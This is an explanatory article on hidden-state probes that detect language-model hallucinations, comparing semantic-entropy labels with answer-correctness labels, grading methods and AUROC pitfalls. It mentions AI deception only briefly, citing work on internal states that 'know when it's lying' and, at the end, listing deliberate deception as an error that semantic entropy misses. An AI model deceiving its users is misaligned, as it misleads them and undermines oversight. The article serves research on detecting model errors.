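# Training hidden-state probes to detect hallucinations: semantic entropy or answer correctness as the target

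## What a hidden-state probe is and what it can be trained to predict

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent but false answers, commonly called hallucinations. One way to detect them is with a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a question and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Because the language model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

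A probe learns from labelled examples, and researchers disagree about what the labels should record. The obvious choice is whether the model's answer was correct. The alternative is semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy labels don't require knowing the correct answers, yet their proponents hold that probes trained on them better detect errors on unfamiliar questions.

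### Hallucinations and confidently wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. For their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the lead author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) write that even the most capable models still hallucinate, often in a highly confident tone.

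In the birthday case, the three answers disagree, which is a warning sign even to someone who doesn't know the birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random numbers the software draws. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may give the correct protein variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next. The paper distinguishes confabulations from errors that asking again does not expose because the model repeats them every time, for instance when its training data contained a common misconception.

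Hallucination in the broad sense means any fluent answer that is factually wrong when compared with a reference answer or fact-checked, whether or not the model gives it consistently. A confidently wrong answer is one the model gives consistently, so its semantic entropy is low, and even a perfect predictor of semantic entropy would classify it as safe.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position. Llama-2-7B, which many of the experiments use, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A 30-token question with a 10-token answer produces roughly 1,280 of these lists, and the experimenter has to pick one or a few to give the probe.

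Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried two token positions that have since become common choices. The token before generating is the last token of the prompt. Its hidden state exists before the model writes any of its answer, so a probe there could be used to stop a bad answer from being written. The second-last token is the last token of the answer before the end marker. Its hidden state reflects the finished answer, which should help the probe, but the answer has already been generated by then.

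The word "probe" goes back to work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a simple classifier to the output of each layer of a neural network. They compared these classifiers to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. Training changes only the probe, not the network. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that a probe can be trained to predict any label, including one unrelated to the network's original task.

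For a yes-or-no label the usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability $p$ by the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight, adds up the products, adds $b$, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss over $n$ examples,

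$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the label, 1 or 0, of example $i$. The loss is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. In practice there is also a penalty on large weights, and with reason. A probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while Farquhar and colleagues, for example, had 400 training questions per dataset. With more weights than examples a probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, whatever they are, so its score on the training questions is worth very little.

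A probe may not need a classifier more elaborate than logistic regression. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that logistic regression did about as well as boosted decision trees and small neural networks, although the inputs were features of the model's attention mechanism rather than hidden states.

Only the label $y$ distinguishes the two kinds of probe. The hidden states, the formula and the fitting procedure can be identical. In a semantic entropy probe, $y$ is 1 when semantic entropy is high, while in a correctness probe, which some papers call an accuracy probe or a PC probe (for "probability of correctness"), $y$ records whether the answer was right or wrong. A probe's name does not always match its label. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) includes a detector called "Semantic Entropy Probe" that is actually a correctness probe, because its training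 label is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer. Some targets fall between the two. One of those compared in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) is the fraction of a question's sampled answers that are wrong, which requires both repeated sampling and reference answers.

### Greedy answers, sampled answers and their cost

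At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question should yield the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At temperature 1 these are the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1.

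Work on semantic entropy needs both greedy decoding and sampling. Kossen and colleagues generated one greedy answer to each question, which they judged for correctness, and then sampled ten more at temperature 1 to compute semantic entropy. Semantic entropy therefore describes the spread of answers to a question, and only indirectly the one answer a user would see, which can be correct even when the sampled answers differ in meaning.

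Sampling several answers takes a lot of computation because the model must run through all its layers again for each new token. An answer of twenty tokens takes about twenty runs, and ten such answers take about two hundred. The answers must then be compared to find which ones mean the same, and estimates of how much computation this adds differ. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used a language model of 1.5 billion parameters for the comparisons and found that they added little, since one comparison took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Their Oxford research group, OATML, later estimated the total at around ten times the computation of a plain answer, with perhaps five samples and the rest spent on comparisons. That estimate appears in the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which shares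 its title with the journal article. Kossen and colleagues give a five- to tenfold increase. Ten times is a fair round figure for ten samples, but the true multiple depends on the number of answers sampled and the method used to compare them.

To train a semantic entropy probe, the experimenter still has to sample several answers to each training question, but only once. After that, the model needs to generate only one answer to each new question, or none if the probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins.

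### AUROC, and familiar and unfamiliar questions

Most of the experiments report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the risk scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives three right answers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right answers. The wrong answer at 0.6 outranks two of them, and so does the one at 0.4. Seven pairs out of nine are in the proper order, and the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

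AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector halved all six, the AUROC would still be 0.78, even though the scores would be quite different as probabilities. The AUROC also does not depend on the threshold an operator sets for withholding answers. In the example, releasing everything below 0.5 lets through one wrong answer among three, while a threshold of 0.35 lets through none. Phillips and colleagues therefore argue that a strong AUROC does not guarantee reliable behaviour when the permitted error rate is very low.

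A probe's AUROC also depends on which labels its scores are tested against. Kossen and colleagues compute AUROC in two ways for the same semantic entropy probe, once for telling high semantic entropy from low and once for telling wrong answers from right. A high AUROC on the first test shows that the probe has learned its training target. It doesn't directly measure how well the probe detects errors, so it isn't comparable with a correctness probe's AUROC for detecting them.

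The choice of test questions matters at least as much. An in-distribution test uses held-out questions from a dataset used in training, while an out-of-distribution test uses questions from a dataset that wasn't. This work often uses four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (queries that people typed into Google). A probe might be trained on the first three and tested on the fourth. Kossen and colleagues consider out-of-distribution tests more realistic because users' questions will rarely match a training set. These tests can also expose a probe that has learned a shortcut. For example, if a model is good at geography and bad at film, a correctness probe can score well by detecting the subject of the question, but this will fail on a dataset with other subjects.

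### How semantic entropy became a training target

Work on correctness labels starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before answering it. For each training question they sampled thirty answers at temperature 1. A question with twenty right answers and ten wrong ones entered the training set twenty times with the label "know" and ten times with the label "don't know". They trained the whole language model along with the added classifier, so this was not yet a probe in the strict sense. Trained only on TriviaQA, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out TriviaQA questions. On other tasks, its AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for mathematical word problems and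 0.606 for completing stories.

Kadavath and colleagues also worried that such a classifier might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether the particular model can answer it. They compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that it alone got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second model showed a similar gap. The prediction therefore contains some information about the individual model, but not much.

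Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model untouched and trained a classifier on its hidden states. Their labels concerned sentences and not answers: they assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested on a topic absent from training. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for another. On 245 statements that the first of these models had itself written, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and a better-chosen cut-off brought the best layer up to 71%. (The overview in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these classifiers as linear. They were in fact small neural networks with three hidden layers.)

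Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy to measure uncertainty without labels or training. They objected that classifiers like that of Kadavath and colleagues need task-specific labels and seem unreliable out-of-distribution. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings, computed after grouping answers that mean the same thing. A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is therefore not counted as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues refined the method and published it in *Nature* in June 2024. They compared it with several others, including a correctness probe, which was a logistic regression trained on the model's final hidden state to predict whether an answer was correct.

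In the same month, Kossen and colleagues combined the two lines of work by keeping the logistic regression and replacing its label with high or low semantic entropy. They reasoned that semantic entropy, as a property of the model itself, should be easier to find in its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on graders who make mistakes. A serious objection is that a semantic entropy probe approximates a quantity that is itself only a proxy for error, and either step can introduce errors. A correctness probe is trained to predict error directly, including confidently wrong answers, if enough reliable labels are available.

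Deciding between these two arguments requires measuring three things: which target gives a probe that detects errors better on familiar data, which gives a probe that transfers better to new datasets, and how closely each probe matches the full semantic-entropy sampling it would replace.

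## Making the semantic-entropy labels

For each training question, the experimenter has the language model answer once greedily, to get the hidden state, and ten times by sampling, to get the label. In the procedure of Kossen and colleagues, which later work follows with small variations, an entailment model sorts the ten samples into groups with the same meaning. The experimenter then computes an entropy from the group sizes and labels it "high" or "low" using a cut-off.

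### Sampling the answers

The software saves the hidden state while the model processes the question and writes the greedy answer. The label describes only the ten samples, even if the hidden state comes from the second-last token, so it doesn't depend on whether the greedy answer agrees with most of them. Farquhar et al. and Phillips et al. use an answer sampled at temperature 0.1 instead of the greedy one, which is nearly equivalent.

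The ten samples are drawn at temperature 1. Kossen and colleagues, like Farquhar and colleagues, restrict each draw to the 50 most probable next tokens, and among those to the likeliest ones that together make up 90% of the probability. This removes rare continuations and should lower the entropy a little. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled without either restriction.

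The prompt controls the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues got short answers, averaging about 15 characters, by giving five worked examples and asking for an answer "as briefly as possible". They got longer answers, averaging about 100 characters, by asking for a single brief sentence.

### Grouping the answers by meaning

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. "Schubert was born in Vienna in 1797" entails "Schubert was born in Vienna", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, so the two count as different in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues give the entailment model the question along with each answer, because the meaning of a short answer can depend on the question. "Paris" is not a claim by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it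 means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

To judge entailment between short answers, Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. For long answers, they used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

The grouping algorithm processes the answers in order, starting a group with the first. Each later answer joins an existing group if it and that group's first member entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. Grouping ten answers takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with up to two entailment checks per comparison. Comparing only with the first member is safe if two answers that mean the same as a third always mean the same as each other. Entailment models make mistakes, so the order of the answers can sometimes change the groups.

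Farquhar and colleagues give an example of answers being grouped too finely. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama-2-70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The entailment model put these in separate groups, so the method classified a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

Differences in length cause the same problem more generally. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming the capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, although both answers in each pair state the same fact.

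McCabe and colleagues obtained more reassuring figures. One person sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning, and the researchers compared these groupings with two-way entailment judgments from a DeBERTa model. On average, the two agreed on 85% of pairs for questions whose answers had several meanings and on 89% for questions whose answers all meant the same. The findings are compatible because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs with very different lengths, whereas answers to a single prompt tend to have a similar form. Even so, when all the answers meant the same, the entailment model separated about one pair in nine.

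Several papers sort the answers differently. *SEReDeEP* (2025) merges two answers only if two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both find entailment in both directions, a stricter rule that should produce more groups. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) convert each answer, together with its question, into a vector and group the vectors that lie close together, without testing for entailment. This risks grouping answers with different meanings, because sentences on the same subject tend to have similar vectors even when they contradict each other. When Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, an off-the-shelf sentence encoder still gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91.

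Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to tell whether two answers to a question state the same fact. It raised the best average AUROC of sampling-based detectors from 0.68 to 0.76, but a probe trained on labels from the better groups may not improve as much. The encoder was also trained on answers marked correct or incorrect, but only once, on one dataset. Raveendran and colleagues tune their grouping thresholds against correctness separately for each model and dataset, so using their method to make labels would require reference answers.

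### Computing the entropy

Suppose the $N$ samples fall into $K$ groups, with $n_k$ samples in group $k$. The share of each group serves as its probability, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}.$$

This is discrete semantic entropy, the version that Kossen and colleagues used, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 0.90 nats. With ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to log 10, or 2.30, when they all differ.

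The formula for $p_k$ in the paper by Kossen and colleagues contains a misprint. It divides by $K$, the number of groups, instead of $N$, the number of samples. With that divisor, groups of 6, 3 and 1 samples would have "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 1/3, and the entropy would be negative. Farquhar and colleagues print the correct divisor.

The original version weights each answer by how probable the model found it:

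$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} q(s)}{\sum_{\text{all } s} q(s)}, \qquad q(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of answers in group $k$, $x$ is the prompt, and $L$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$. Suppose that two sampled answers are Paris, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and a third is Lyon, with a weight of 0.2. The Paris group then has probability 1.4/1.6, or 0.875, and the entropy is 0.38. The discrete version would give the Paris group a probability of two thirds and an entropy of 0.64.

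Averaging the logarithms over the tokens keeps an answer from losing weight just because it is long. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. The resulting weights are no longer true probabilities and can add up to more than 1, as they do for Paris, so the formula divides by their total. Raveendran and colleagues skip the averaging and use the full probability of each answer.

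The choice between the versions seems to matter little in practice. McCabe and colleagues compared the group probabilities from the two methods across five models and found them almost identical on average. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version detected errors about as well as the other. The discrete version also has the advantage of not needing token probabilities.

Using only ten samples is a more serious problem. If the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples agree and the measured entropy is 0. The measured entropy falls further below the true value when a question has many possible answers. McCabe and colleagues compared discrete entropy from ten samples with likelihood-weighted entropy from a hundred, which they treated as the true value. The mean squared error on BioASQ was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model,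 or a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68.

They reduced the error with a correction based on the ecological problem of estimating how many species a survey has missed. When many meanings appear only once, there are probably others that the samples missed. The correction lowered the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83 without more samples.

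The shortfall should affect a high-or-low label less than the entropy value itself. It is largest for questions with many different answers, and ten samples are usually enough to label those questions high-entropy.

### Choosing the cut between high and low

Kossen and colleagues give two reasons for training their probe on high-or-low labels rather than on the entropy itself. They ultimately want to predict whether an answer is right or wrong, which is also binary, and two classifiers are easier to compare than a classifier and a regression model. Neither reason implies that binary labels produce a better detector.

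To choose the cut $\gamma$, they borrow a rule from regression trees, a method that repeatedly splits data into more uniform groups:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma} \sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

The two barred terms are the average entropies below and above the cut. The rule picks the cut that puts the entropies on each side closest to that side's average.

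Take six questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.03, 1.61 and 2.30. Such values arise when the ten samples all agree (twice), split 9 to 1, split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, form five pairs, and all differ. There are four places to cut:

| Cut between | Low side | High side | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.33 | 0, 0 | 0.33, 1.03, 1.61, 2.30 | 2.11 |
| 0.33 and 1.03 | 0, 0, 0.33 | 1.03, 1.61, 2.30 | 0.88 |
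| 1.03 and 1.61 | 0, 0, 0.33, 1.03 | 1.61, 2.30 | 0.95 |
| 1.61 and 2.30 | 0, 0, 0.33, 1.03, 1.61 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The best cut falls between 0.33 and 1.03, but it beats the alternatives only narrowly. Adding a few more questions to the set could easily move the cut above 1.03, which would change the question at 1.03 from high to low. Grouping errors can also change a label. If differences in wording alone split ten equivalent answers into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the question's entropy rises from 0 to 1.03 and its label becomes high.

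A simpler rule labels half of the questions high and half low. Kossen and colleagues tried this on sentence-length answers from Llama-2-70B, testing in-distribution, and it did slightly worse than the best split. Phillips and colleagues cut at the median of the training questions, which gives the same split unless many questions share the same entropy. Many often do. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found a large cluster of questions at zero. Suppose the six entropies were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.33 and 2.30. The median would be 0, so a single dissenting sample would be enough to label the fifth question high, whereas the best split would label it low.

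Another option is to leave out questions with intermediate entropy. For sentence-length answers, Kossen and colleagues dropped the training questions whose entropy lay between the 55% and 80% quantiles. They report a mild improvement for semantic entropy probes and none for correctness probes, and they found the step unnecessary with Llama-3-70B. Dropping those questions also leaves the classes unbalanced. If the threshold between low and high entropy lies inside the omitted range, 55 low-entropy questions remain for every 20 high-entropy ones.

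### Soft labels and regression

A hard cut gives an entropy of 0.33 the same label as 0, and 1.03 the same label as 2.30. It also gives opposite labels to two questions just on either side of it, even though sampling noise could account for the difference. The cut also depends on the training set. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the background passages for TriviaQA questions, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. A question with an entropy of 1 could reasonably count as low in the set without passages and high in the set with them.

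Logistic regression recovers some of the lost detail because it returns a probability and not just a class. But this is the probability that the question's semantic entropy is above the cut, not an estimate of how far above, because the training labels do not contain that information.

Soft labels keep more of the information in the entropy than binary labels do. Kossen and colleagues passed each entropy through an S-shaped function centred on the best cut and trained the probe on the resulting values between 0 and 1. With a cut of 0.68 and the standard logistic function, entropies of 0, 1.03 and 2.30 would become 0.34, 0.59 and 0.83. Early results showed no improvement over binary labels, but the paper gives no figures for them, so they are weak evidence against soft labels.

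The most direct test would train one probe on the raw entropies and another on the binary labels, using the same hidden states, and compare how well they detect errors. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, though some work is closely related. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) fits a regression from hidden states to the probability of a meaning, and uses it to speed up text generation. This suggests that hidden states can support a continuous semantic target, although the target there is the probability of one meaning, not the spread over all of them. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) predicts a whole distribution over meanings from the hidden state of the prompt. One can use this distribution to calculate how widely the answers spread and how typical a given answer is, while a single entropy value cannot show both.

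*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu et al., 2025) trains a second classifier on a probe's prediction of semantic entropy and a measure of how hesitantly the model words its answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, this classifier reached AUROCs of 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.572 on NQ Open, compared with 0.669 and 0.541 for the standard semantic entropy probe. Because the classifier has the extra measure and also learns from hallucination labels, the improvement does not show that a finer target helps.

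The case for regression is plausible but largely untested. The regression target would also contain more measurement error, because estimates from ten samples are far too low when the true entropy is high and can never exceed 2.30.

### What the labels need and what they cost

None of these steps uses a reference answer. The experimenter needs a set of questions, a language model whose hidden states are accessible, and a way of grouping answers. Kossen and colleagues took their questions from standard datasets, but they point out that unlabelled text or questions written by another model would also work and would allow much larger training sets.

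The choice of questions still affects what the probe learns. Answers to a yes-or-no question have essentially two possible meanings, so their entropy can hardly exceed log 2, or 0.69, even if the model is guessing. BioASQ contains many such questions. Kossen and colleagues think probes on Llama-2-7B predicted semantic entropy so well on BioASQ, even from early layers, because recognising a yes-or-no question was enough.

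An open question can get a high label even if the model never answers it wrongly. McCabe and colleagues built a dataset of such questions, including "Name a continent on Earth", to which a model can give any of seven correct answers. Ji and colleagues note that a model that declines to answer a question every time has low semantic entropy, because its refusals all mean the same thing, so a probe would learn to treat such questions like ones the model can answer. Confidently wrong answers also get low labels.

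Generating the samples takes most of the compute. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 training examples for short answers. At ten samples each, that is 20,000 sampled answers and at most 180,000 entailment checks. For sentence-length answers they used 1,000 examples, but each answer took about six times as many tokens. They estimate that all the results in the paper took about 300 hours of GPU time, including the correctness probes and the other methods they compared. Fitting the probe to the finished training data needs only a CPU.

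The number of samples can vary between questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that samples only until its entropy estimate is good enough, which could also reduce the computation needed for labelling. The entropies are specific to the model that produced the samples, so a probe for a different model needs a new set of labels.

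## Making the correctness labels, and where the two kinds disagree

A correctness label records whether one answer was right. The experimenter usually compares the greedy answer with the reference answer that comes with the dataset. Because there are thousands of answers, most researchers grade them with either a formula that counts shared words or a second language model, rather than by hand. Both methods make mistakes that end up in the labels.

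### Grading by word overlap

The usual formula is the F1 score. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Kossen and colleagues grade short answers with SQuAD F1, the version of the F1 score developed for the SQuAD dataset. ROUGE-1, a measure from text summarisation research, is calculated in almost the same way. ROUGE-L counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts.

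A yes-or-no label also requires a cut-off. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) uses ROUGE-1 with a cut-off of 0.3. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the cut-offs in other papers, including 0.3 for SQuAD F1 in Farquhar and colleagues' work and 0.5 for ROUGE-L in several others.

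*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of answers that word overlap grades badly. With a cut-off of 0.3, all three of these get the wrong label:

| Question | Model's answer | Reference | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 1813 | 0.15 | wrong |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Elevation | Relief | 0 | wrong |
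| How many episodes of *Grey's Anatomy* season 14? | 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 0.50 | right |

The most common error is rejecting correct answers because they are long. If the reference is a single word, an answer of $n$ words that contains it scores $2/(n+1)$, so a correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3.

The choice of grader can change the labels greatly. When Mistral-7B answered NQ Open questions without worked examples in the prompt, 7.8% of its answers were correct by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by a language-model judge, so the two graders must have disagreed on at least 31% of the answers. Five worked examples, which encourage short answers, narrowed the gap, with 20.9% correct by ROUGE-L and 35.8% by the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B with the same examples, the figures were 28.1% and 29.2%.

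Suresh and colleagues support their cut-off with earlier work in which ROUGE labels matched human labels 96% of the time. That rate is plausible for answers of a few words, but it can't be assumed to hold for a model that answers in sentences.

One remedy is to use recall alone, because extra words don't lower it. Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L recall, with a cut-off of 1, agreed with human raters better than the F1 scores did. But a response that lists several wrong answers alongside the right one can still be labelled correct.

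### Grading with a language model

For sentence-length answers, Kossen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same. They later switched to the cheaper GPT-4o. Llama-2-70B got 85.0% of TriviaQA questions right when it answered in sentences and GPT-4 graded it, and 75.7% when it answered briefly and was graded by F1. The other three datasets show similar gaps, of 9 to 13 percentage points. The longer answers may have been better, but the same gaps would appear if F1 were a stricter grader than GPT-4.

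In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge the factual accuracy of each answer. They rejected ROUGE-L and sentence-similarity scores because reference answers are often incomplete and cut-offs are arbitrary. They also worried that a grader's errors could be related to the uncertainty scores under test.

LLM judges agree with human graders more than ROUGE-L does, but their labels still contain errors. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ Open. ROUGE-L and the judge, GPT-4o mini, each caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong to be wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers had picked answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge often disagreed, so error rates on ordinary answers should be lower. Across all the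 answers from three datasets, with worked examples in the prompt, the judge accepted about 13% of the Llama answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, and 26% of the Mistral ones.

Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and compared their ratings with those of seven automatic methods. Language-model judges agreed best with the human raters. However, the raters were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their agreement with a judge is evidence that the judge compares texts well, not that the reference is correct.

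Making correctness labels also requires deciding how to count refusals. Suresh and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* count "I don't know" as a hallucination, although it states nothing false. This hardly matters for some models, but Llama-3.1-8B refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ Open questions when its prompt contained worked examples. These refusals made up about 27% of the answers the judge labelled wrong. A correctness probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict refusals.

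### How grading errors distort AUROC

Grading errors affect the test as well as the training, because the same kind of label usually serves for both. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that are really right. If these errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, a derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(1 - a - b).$$

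When $a$ and $b$ are both 10%, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have 0.74. The distance between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every detector, so their ranking does not change.

The ranking of detectors can change when labelling errors are related to the detectors' scores. Word overlap penalises long answers, so a detector that treats long answers as risky will look good. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the length of Mistral's answers, used alone as a risk score, beat full semantic-entropy sampling when ROUGE-L supplied the labels (average AUROC 0.908 against 0.782) but did worse when the judge supplied them (0.644 against 0.712).

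A correctness probe is especially vulnerable to length bias in word-overlap labels. At the second-last token, it may be able to infer the answer's length, and if word overlap supplies both the training and test labels, learning to use length raises its score. A semantic entropy probe is not trained on correctness labels, but it could still benefit from the bias because semantic entropy also correlated with answer length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

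### Questions without a reference answer

Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no reference answer. To label the chatbot's answers for correctness, an experimenter can pay experts, check the answers against documents, or have a judge model grade them from its own knowledge. The last option is cheap, but a judge is unlikely to catch a mistake that it would make itself. If the judge and the probed model learned the same misconception, the judge will label the wrong answer correct, and the probe will learn to classify that mistake as correct.

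Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that correctness probes may be limited where annotation is scarce, because they need labelled examples. They test only short questions with reference answers, because hallucination is harder to define in long texts. Experimenters can still make semantic entropy labels when annotation is scarce or texts are long, provided they can sort the answers by meaning.

### One answer or the whole question

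Answers to the same question can differ in correctness, but semantic entropy assigns them all one number, so it cannot identify the right one. Suresh and colleagues report that Llama-7B's greedy answers were wrong on 42.7% of the TriviaQA test questions, while 76.9% of the answers it sampled at temperature 1 to those questions were wrong. Many questions must therefore have had a right greedy answer and several wrong samples.

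A correctness probe can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same prompt only if it uses a hidden state that depends on the answer, such as the one at the answer's second-last token. The hidden state at the last token before generation is the same whichever answer follows.

The same set of answers also provides more correctness labels than semantic entropies. Suresh and colleagues graded the greedy answer and ten samples for each of 5,000 TriviaQA training questions, which gave them 55,000 correctness labels. The same samples would give only 5,000 semantic entropies, one per question.

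### The four combinations

Crossing high and low entropy with right and wrong answers gives four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" every time. | Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney" every time. |
| High entropy | Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* appeared, the model greedily answers "1813", but its samples range from 1811 to 1816. | Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin". |

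Kossen and colleagues use the two French examples to explain why sampling works. The two kinds of label disagree in the Australian and *Pride and Prejudice* examples, which are hypothetical.

A right answer can have high entropy because the model spreads probability across several answers and the most likely one happens to be correct. The high entropy can also come from grouping the sampled answers wrongly, as with BSkyB's launch date. A semantic entropy probe learns to flag such questions, and each flag on a right answer is a false positive when the probe is used to detect errors.

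The "Sydney" answer is confidently wrong. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues list errors that semantic entropy won't catch: false facts or faulty styles of reasoning that a model learned in training, errors in new settings where its training does not apply, and deliberate deception. They expect these to need different solutions.

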